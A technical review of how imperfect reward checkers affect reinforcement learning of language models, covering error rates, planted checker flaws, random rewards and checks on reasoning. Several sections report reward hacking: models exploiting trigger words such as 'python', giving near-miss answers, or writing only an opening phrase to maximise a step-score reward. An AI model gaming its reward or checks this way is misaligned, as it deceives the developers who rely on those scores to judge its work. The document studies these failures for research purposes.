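J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

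GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. With many solutions per question, the average advantage of a right answer therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a question are right. With a perfect checker, the mean reward is 0.4 and σ is 0.49, so right answers get an advantage of +1.22 and wrong ones −0.82, a gap of 2.04. If the checker instead rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, the mean reward is 0.44 and σ is 0.50. The average advantages shrink to +0.73 and −0.48, a gap of 1.21. Training still favours right answers, but the gap is about 40% smaller.

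Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how the share b of wrong answers to a question changes over time:

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, b falls towards zero. If J is zero, b does not change, and if J is negative, b rises towards 1. In this idealised model, random errors with a positive J slow learning down but do not change where it ends. The equation also implies that a model that never solves a question (b = 1) cannot learn to, however good the checker.

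Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming problems and adding artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the errors still lowered the final scores after two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

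Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same J. The formula J/σ suggests that this depends on how often the model is right. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the gap between right and wrong answers is 0.89 with 60% false negatives and 10% false positives, but 0.62 with the two rates swapped. For a model that is right 90% of the time, false negatives do more damage. The programming model was wrong on most problems, so its results fit the formula but may not apply to stronger models.

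Extra training may not make up for random errors in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial checker errors and varied the number of solutions per question. The loss of accuracy persisted even with far more computation. A penalty for drifting from a reference model can also make the loss permanent. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and according to Gupta and Joshi, that point depends on J.

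### Whether models tolerate 40% reversed rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards, compared with 72.02% when 40% of questions were reversed. Training failed when 50% were reversed.

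These results fit the theory. Reversing 40% of rewards makes both error rates 40%, so J is 0.2, and reversing 50% makes J 0. The published curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which is less than one pass through the problems, so the model had little chance to memorise which questions had reversed rewards.

The rise from 5% probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 41.6% for the same untrained model with a different prompt, so much of the rise may have come from learning to give answers the checker could extract.

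Lv and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates checker errors because solutions with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Because Qwen2.5-7B can come close to its best score without any information about which answers are right, it is a poor model for measuring how much damage checker errors do.

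Results are less reassuring for other models and other kinds of random error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. This casts doubt on Lv and colleagues' assumption that reversing the rewards of individual solutions, rather than whole questions, would only slow training.

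Groups in which every solution is right may explain part of this difference. If the checker reverses all eight rewards in such a group, the rewards stay equal, so GRPO gets no gradient. If it reverses only one, that right solution gets an advantage of −2.65.

### Delay, plateau and collapse in decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the exact answer, so they could track the model's true accuracy regardless of what the flawed checker rewarded. They generated new sums throughout training so the model could not succeed by memorising answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four solutions per question.

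The checker in each run made one kind of error. It reversed verdicts at random, rejected right answers that contained a certain LaTeX marker, accepted any answer close enough to the right one, or accepted any solution that contained a certain word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
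|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in solutions with displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
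| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind that of a run with a perfect checker but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy falls.

The word "delay" understates one result. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers, but only 6.1 points lower when the checker accepted half of its wrong ones, although J is 0.5 in both cases. This fits the calculation above, because OLMo was right most of the time by the end of training. Qwen lost slightly more from false positives, but both of its losses were small.

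Systematic false negatives did less damage because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected solutions with displayed formulas, the models stopped writing such formulas and then improved normally. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But a model can't avoid false negatives that depend on the question, so if a checker rejects every answer in some field, the model learns nothing from that field.

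With the 10% tolerance, the models soon learned to give answers that were close enough to pass. By about step 50, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer, so nearly all rewards were equal and GRPO had little to learn from. Real checkers use much smaller tolerances, such as the 10⁻⁴ in the cascade from Xin's audit. But when Egashira and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned model, even a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ caused a plateau, and larger ones caused a collapse.

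The two keywords led to different results because they came with different ways of solving the problem. A model that learned to write "Certainly" usually put the word at the start and then did the sum correctly, while one that learned to write "python" imitated a computer program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, the "python" model gave about −33.05 instead of the correct 79.637.

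### Which false positives a model learns to exploit

Egashira and colleagues explain such differences by the trigger's conditional advantage. To calculate it, they score a group of solutions with a perfect checker, work out the usual GRPO advantages, and average them over the solutions that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the solutions containing t.

Suppose two of four solutions are right, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in both right solutions and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one right solution and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33. A positive value means solutions with the phrase tend to be better than those without it.

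They tested the idea by training OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any solution containing a particular three-word phrase. The table gives four examples.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Plateau |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Collapse |
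| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Little effect |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct working, even if it is rare at first. The model eventually uses it in nearly every solution, and right and wrong answers then get the same reward. A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage makes the model worse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear before it does much harm.

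In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the kind that is most common at the start grows fastest and eventually displaces the others. If the same holds for wrong solutions that the checker accepts, a kind that is common at the start is more likely to take over than a rare one.

A trigger also has to work reliably to make training collapse completely. When the checker accepted "python" solutions only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, training was close to normal. Right answers earned the reward every time, so they earned more reward on average than the trigger did.

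A model can't learn to exploit a checker's error if it never produces the output that triggers it. The instruction-trained model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. The same checker can therefore ruin one model's training without affecting another's.

### How a lower error rate can do more harm

One of the planted checkers accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, whether above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then changed it to accept only those above, or only those below. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

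A checker that accepts errors in only one direction rewards the model for aiming away from the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's errors usually stay within a few units. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model earns the most reward by aiming at 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the model is safer aiming at 105, because a small error in either direction still passes, so training teaches it to overestimate.

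A checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how the training will end. It measures how often the checker misjudges the current model's solutions, but not which checker mistakes the model can learn to trigger, or whether they will make its answers worse.

Occasional use of a perfect checker can limit the damage. In runs that would otherwise plateau, using it on one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step.

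In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Once the flawed checker accepted every solution, it produced no gradient, so the model learned only from the training steps that used the perfect checker.

The outcomes were similar with other training algorithms, different random seeds and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments used only one arithmetic task. Most of the planted errors also occurred every time the trigger appeared, and natural errors may be less consistent.

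Model judges have nevertheless produced similar failures. In one run in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the model learned to submit empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge that accepted generic opening phrases. During training against it, 94.26% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Weak unit tests that raised only the training reward

Natural false positives do not always harm the model. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The original MBPP dataset has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 and catches many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

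Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, doing five runs of 400 GRPO steps with each. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 other problems.

Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Their accuracy on the other problems was 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Two other small models also showed no large loss.

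A wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time, so these errors are systematic. They also gave the model some incentive to write wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, none of the passing programs also passed the extra tests. Every positive advantage in those groups went to a program that failed the extra tests.

Even so, the share of such programs among those rewarded barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught it new ones. This may be because the mistakes had little in common. Unlike the word "Certainly", which works on every question, a wrong program that passes three tests for one problem is unlikely to help with another.

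Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or a time limit, so the extra tests themselves produced false negatives.

The experiment was probably too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Training raised accuracy on the unused MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so even a loss of 0.7 points would be about a quarter of the gain. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might also learn to exploit the weak tests.

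Developers can predict which problems will produce wrongly rewarded programs. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share correlated strongly (0.80) with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. On problems with at least one such failure, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems.

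### Corrections that use estimated error rates

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The backward correction gives an adjusted reward that matches the true one on average. For a reward r of 0 or 1, the adjustment is

adjusted reward = (r − p) / (1 − p − n).

If both error rates are 20%, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the formula divides by J, so the rewards become more extreme as the checker gets worse, reaching 3 and −2 when both error rates are 40%.

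The adjustment has to come after GRPO's normalisation. Because the adjustment shifts and scales every reward in a group in the same way, normalising afterwards would produce the same advantages as making no adjustment. For the same reason, it adds no information about which solutions are right. Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. It gives accepted solutions a weight of n in the update and rejected ones a weight of n − 1. If n is 20%, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and right answers average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong answers average −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. This average is negative whenever the checker is better than chance, so training moves away from wrong answers without dividing by J. Cai and colleagues report that this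 version learns faster and stays stable under heavier noise.

Gupta and Joshi estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the solutions that the rules reject to a small model judge. They report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain answer formats. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A similar method in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with learned reward models.

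Both papers assume that the chance of a checker error depends only on whether the answer is right. That assumption fails when the reference answer is wrong, which may be why the forward correction did not help with the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either method against exploitable false positives. There is little reason to expect either to work. In the example with 20% error rates, a wrong answer that triggers acceptance gets the same adjusted reward, 1.33, as a right one. The estimated error rates also become outdated as the model learns to use the trigger more often.

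### Why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were correct. In one experiment, every solution had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1, so J was 0 and the theory predicts no improvement. Yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding any boxed answer raised it 13.8 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from such rewards, and some got worse.

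The researchers attribute the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, which the model could not run. Of these, 60.9% were correct, compared with about a third of the solutions without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 percentage points.

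Clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, could explain why random rewards strengthened that habit. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Even if random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, this limit can favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues saw no consistent improvement, although individual runs improved or worsened by chance. In their revised paper, they attribute the effect to clipping but warn that gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in ability.

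Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.60% of the problems correctly, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

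*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects both explanations. It argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that a more accurate model benefits because it produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The paper also reports gains with models other than Qwen. It argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but the model may still have seen the test questions.

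Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that memorised test questions can't explain, because the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of initial training and the other shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data. They trained each version on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination.

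| Solutions written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even when both versions trained on identical solutions and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it did not fully use.

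Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. After this training, a version of the model that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% on real problems, but only if the prompt kept its general instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

Judging random rewards by their best runs exaggerates their effect. The average gain was only 4.5 points in the group whose best run reached 80.0%. A developer would also need correct answers to identify the best run, and using them would bring back the information that the random rewards left out.

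The causes remain in dispute and may differ between models. But the finding already affects how to read studies that train Qwen2.5-Math with an imperfect checker and test it on MATH-500. If accuracy rises by 20 points, the checker's verdicts may have contributed nothing. Only a run with random rewards on the same model can show how much the verdicts added. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did.

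The same caution applies to TTRL, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 by 27.3 points. Random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on that test by 10.2 points, though with different training questions. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on models outside the Qwen family, it often did not improve them. Zhu and Kang's results are easier to interpret because they compared correct and wrong labels on the same model and included a run that rewarded only the format.

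Few studies check for this problem by using other models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. The survey recommends runs with random rewards and format rewards, more than one model family, and test questions newer than the model. AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

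## Checks on the reasoning as well as the answer

A developer who wants to exclude rationales that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning has to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Let a again be the chance that a sound solution passes and g the chance that an unsound one does. A check on reasoning should lower g, but it usually also rejects some sound solutions, which lowers a. How much a developer should give up in a to lower g depends on their goal, since some models answer well even after training on flawed rationales.

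### Certified deductions in logic puzzles

True-or-false puzzles are a hard case for STaR because a guess passes half the time. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, tried it on PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles with rules such as "Every wumpus is feisty". Each puzzle takes one to five deductions. Their tool, LogicGuide, restricts which deductions a model can write:

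1. The model translates the rules and the statement to be tested into formal notation.
2. When it is ready to make a deduction, it writes a marker. A theorem-proving program then lists every conclusion that follows in one step.
3. The model picks a conclusion from the list, restates it in ordinary language and continues.

The model can still stop partway and guess. Poesia and colleagues therefore compared three ways of choosing training data for LLaMA 13B, running two rounds of STaR with 200 puzzles. Without the tool, training on every rationale that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy. With the tool, training on every solution that reached the right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but lucky guesses still got into the data. Training only on solutions whose answers the tool had certified raised it to as much as 86%.

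The last two versions both used the tool and differed only in the filter, so the gap between them is the best estimate of what certification added. That estimate comes from one model and one small dataset.

Some of the benefit carried over to questions that are hard to formalize. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of reasoning questions from graduate entrance exams. Accuracy was 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on solutions written without LogicGuide, and 65% after training on solutions written with it.

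LogicGuide checks that a conclusion follows from the model's translation, but it doesn't check that the translation is right. Mistranslations led to a formally derived wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions, mostly because the model had dropped a "not". More often, the model gave one relation two names, and the program could then derive nothing further. Sound reasoning can therefore fail the check, and on another puzzle set, ProofWriter, LogicGuide lowered LLaMA's accuracy. A model may also reject a valid deduction. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep, but then called this a contradiction and stopped.

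*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into reinforcement learning. In its method, Proof-R1, each step states the premises it uses, its conclusion and the logical rule that connects them. A solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows, and later steps may rely on it.

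A step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misapplies the named rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every test. The reward for a right answer goes only to steps on the chain that leads to that answer, so valid but irrelevant steps gain nothing from a lucky guess. An invalid step on the chain still shares the reward, although its low step score counts against it.

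Proof-R1 improved answer accuracy on three logic benchmarks with four models. The logic problems it uses have premises already written in formal notation, which avoids the translation errors of LogicGuide but limits where developers can use it. The list of permitted rules can also exclude valid reasoning. Some valid derivations in FOLIO, one of the test sets, needed rules about "all" and "some" that the training system lacked.

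### Follow-up questions about each option

Most commonsense questions have no natural formal version. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, instead test whether a rationale helps a model judge every option in a multiple-choice question. Their method, CREST, samples 16 rationales per question. For each rationale, the model then answers one follow-up question per option about whether that option is correct. With five options, this adds 80 short answers per question.

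CREST keeps a rationale if it led to the right answer to the original question and to no more than t wrong answers to follow-up questions. A second stage trains the model on pairs of rationales to make the better one more probable relative to the other. Some pairs are ranked by the follow-up answers and others by the original answer.

The table gives test accuracy. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions.

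| Training | Llama 3 8B, ReClor | Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | Gemma 7B, ReClor | Gemma 7B, ARC-Challenge | Gemma 7B, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 58.6% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 58.4% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| 16 samples, answer filter only | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| With follow-up filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
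| With filter and preference pairs | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| Answers only, no rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% | 81.9% | 85.6% | 84.4% |

The follow-up filter added 0.5 to 1.7 points. The preference pairs added up to 3.4 more, though part of that gain may come from the pairs based on the original answer. In four of the six comparisons, a model trained to answer without a rationale was more accurate than the full method, by almost 12 points in one case. CREST is therefore easier to justify when developers need rationales as well as answers.

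Some evidence suggests that the rationales improved. When GPT-4o rated rationales for 100 ReClor questions, the average score for logical robustness was 2.66 with the answer filter alone and 2.95 with the full method. Giving more weight to the follow-up pairs raised accuracy on ReClor's hard questions and tended to lower it on the easy ones, which contain biases that a model can exploit.

The best filters were lenient. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked when the filter allowed two wrong follow-up answers out of five. About 60% of the rationales that led to a wrong original answer also led to exactly three correct follow-up answers. A rationale that clearly supports the wrong option would be expected to produce this score, because it leads to wrong answers about that option and the correct one but right answers about the other three. Stricter filters discard much more data, and allowing no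 wrong follow-up answers left only 42% of the CommonsenseQA rationales.

Follow-up questions measure whether a rationale points clearly to the right option, not whether it gives a good reason for choosing it. The STaR rationale that assumed the answer was "stumble" and then concluded "stumble" would probably pass all five questions. A sound rationale that never mentions the other options could fail some.

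### Rubrics written for each problem

Mang and colleagues designed a reward to discourage miracle steps and other flaws in mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. Its instructions include an example rubric for proving that four points form a square, which gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for linking them to the conclusion. The instructions forbid separate criteria for particular methods, so a proof based on diagonals can earn as much as one based on side lengths.

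Gemini then marks sample solutions against these rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce the marks. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model gives each solution a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which the training code divides by 10 to get the reward. The rubric takes one Gemini call per problem, while having Gemini score every step would take about 200, assuming ten solutions of 20 steps each.

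Mang and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model with this reward and another with a reward for right answers alone, using the same set of about 9,000 problems. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The answer-only model solved 26.7% of the problems and the rubric model solved 62.6%. Gemini also found 175 miracle steps in the answer-only model's solutions and 50 in the rubric model's.

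Human labels show a smaller improvement. In the sample that people checked, reasoning was flawed in 38% of the answer-only model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric model's (152 of 456). Both results can be right because they measure different things. But allowing 1,024 attempts also makes Gemini more likely to accept at least one flawed solution. It missed 3% of the flawed solutions that people had identified. If a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 50 times on one problem, and Gemini's misses are independent, there is a 78% chance that Gemini accepts at least one of those solutions.

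The rubric scorer makes mistakes too. By the paper's figures, people or Gemini would find flawed reasoning in 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0, but also in 17.6% of those it gave full marks. The rubric model's solutions contained more errors that did not affect the answer (118, compared with 67 in the answer-only model's), which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed reasoning. They did not test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, so it is unclear how much the rubric format contributed.

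Evidence from other fields suggests that the judge's quality matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a weak judge applied medical rubrics during training. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but other judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge applies a rubric more accurately but cannot make up for criteria missing from it.

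### Step scores as a reward

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Developers can use it to rank finished solutions, or combine the step scores into one reward by taking the last score, the lowest score or the product. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the lowest score is 0.2 and the product is about 0.16. An extra step can never raise the lowest score or the product, so a model trained on either may get the highest reward by attempting very little.

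In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only step scores as the reward. When the reward was the lowest step score in a solution, it reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematical error for the scorer to penalize.

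Training with a second scorer, which used the last step's score, led to elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model had averaged 0.246 and the trained model 0.641, but rewording lowered the trained model's score to 0.472. Style accounted for 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The rest remained after rewording but did not produce many right answers. The experiment shows that rewards can rise without better reasoning. It gives little evidence of how much existing ability a model can lose, because the problems were too hard for this model from the start.

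In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide evidence of such a loss. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, using different rewards.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Right answer | 71.11% | 39.80% | 15.10% |
| 1.5B | Product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 3.61% |
| 1.5B | Right answer, or product of step scores if all answers are wrong | 71.00% | 39.60% | 25.30% |
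| 1.5B | VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% | 27.71% |
| 7B | Right answer | 92.33% | 61.67% | 42.17% |
| 7B | Product of step scores | 92.00% | 61.00% | 40.96% |
| 7B | VeriGate | 92.33% | 62.33% | 45.78% |

The GSM8K scores that Gupta and Joshi cite as a fall from 71.11% to 31.16% are the final scores of two separately trained models, not one model's scores before and after a collapse. The damage also depended on the model being trained, since the same kind of reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by only a third of a point.

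VeriGate uses the answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses step scores only when every answer is wrong, which is when GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. Each step's reward is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, compared with the average for the group. The paper reports an improvement of about 20% for the smaller model, but this is an average of relative gains. The average gain over six benchmarks is 3.0 percentage points, most of it from AMC.

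This design avoids the large loss, but it does not screen out rationales that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If a group contains such a rationale, at least one answer is right, so VeriGate does not use the step scores, and the rationale earns the same reward as it would under ordinary GRPO.

Rejecting solutions that have right answers but low step scores would address the problem more directly, but current scorers may not be accurate enough. When Mang and colleagues tested a step scorer on solutions with right answers, its F1 score for detecting flaws was 0.38, compared with 0.69 for their rubric scorer. Agrawal and colleagues found that, on harder datasets, many solutions with right answers received low step scores. Some of those solutions may have been flawed, but a filter based on the scores would probably also discard sound ones.

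### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so fluent wording does not affect the result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs in Lean and rewards both complete proofs and individual commands, called tactics. If the third of five tactics fails, Lean identifies the error, and the tactics after it also count as invalid. This gives feedback on each step without a learned scorer.

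Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. If someone translates the question about 9 boxes of 5 pens as 9 + 5 instead of 9 × 5, Lean will accept a valid proof that the answer is 14. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks of formal problems. Some statements were vacuous, so a model could prove them without solving the intended problem, and others were impossible to prove.

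Lean can also check answers to questions written in ordinary language. JURY-RL, a method in the same survey, translates the model's most common answer into a formal statement and uses it as the reference answer only if it can prove the statement. This worked about as well as training on true reference answers, with average scores over nine benchmarks of, for example, 35.40 and 35.56. Still, only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Since Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs, most of the errors probably came from mistranslated questions.

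JURY-RL uses Lean to verify the answer but not the rationales that led to it. Once Lean has proved that the answer is 45, a solution containing the step 9 × 5 = 50 still earns the reward if it ends in 45. Lean can check the reasoning only if the model writes it in Lean, and a correct argument that the model cannot express there gets no credit.

### Graded proofs in ordinary language

Olympiad problems often ask for a proof, so there may be no final answer to compare. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write such proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. In one scheme, a proof earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn nothing and gaps that cap the total score.

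During GRPO training, the model writes 16 proofs per problem, and another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, grades each from 0 to 7. The grader has to read responses of up to 50,000 tokens. Qu and colleagues chose this grader because it performed nearly as well as a version six times larger and responded faster. Qwen3 models of up to 120 billion active parameters could not apply all the grading schemes reliably.

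The finished model, QED-Nano, scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of Olympiad-level proof problems, and 57% when it could refine its work over up to 2 million tokens. The graded reward only partly explains these scores. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on 7,500 proofs, some of them incorrect, written by a 685-billion-parameter model, and later training taught it to summarize and improve its own work.

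When there is no final answer to compare, nothing else limits the harm if the grader accepts a bad proof. Detailed milestones could also penalize an unexpected approach. For example, a valid proof that never shows that the sequence is bounded might lose 4 points unless the grader recognizes the alternative. Mang and colleagues tried to avoid this by banning method-specific criteria, but broader criteria leave more to the grader's judgement.

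### Comparing the errors

The table compares the errors that each check can introduce.

| Check | Flawed reasoning it can accept | Sound reasoning it can reject |
|---|---|---|
| Certified deductions | Valid steps from a mistranslated rule | Arguments that the model cannot formalize, or that use a rule outside the system |
| Follow-up questions | Circular arguments for the right option | Arguments that ignore the other options |
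| Rubric or grading scheme | Flaws that the rubric omits or the judge misses | Methods that skip the expected milestones |
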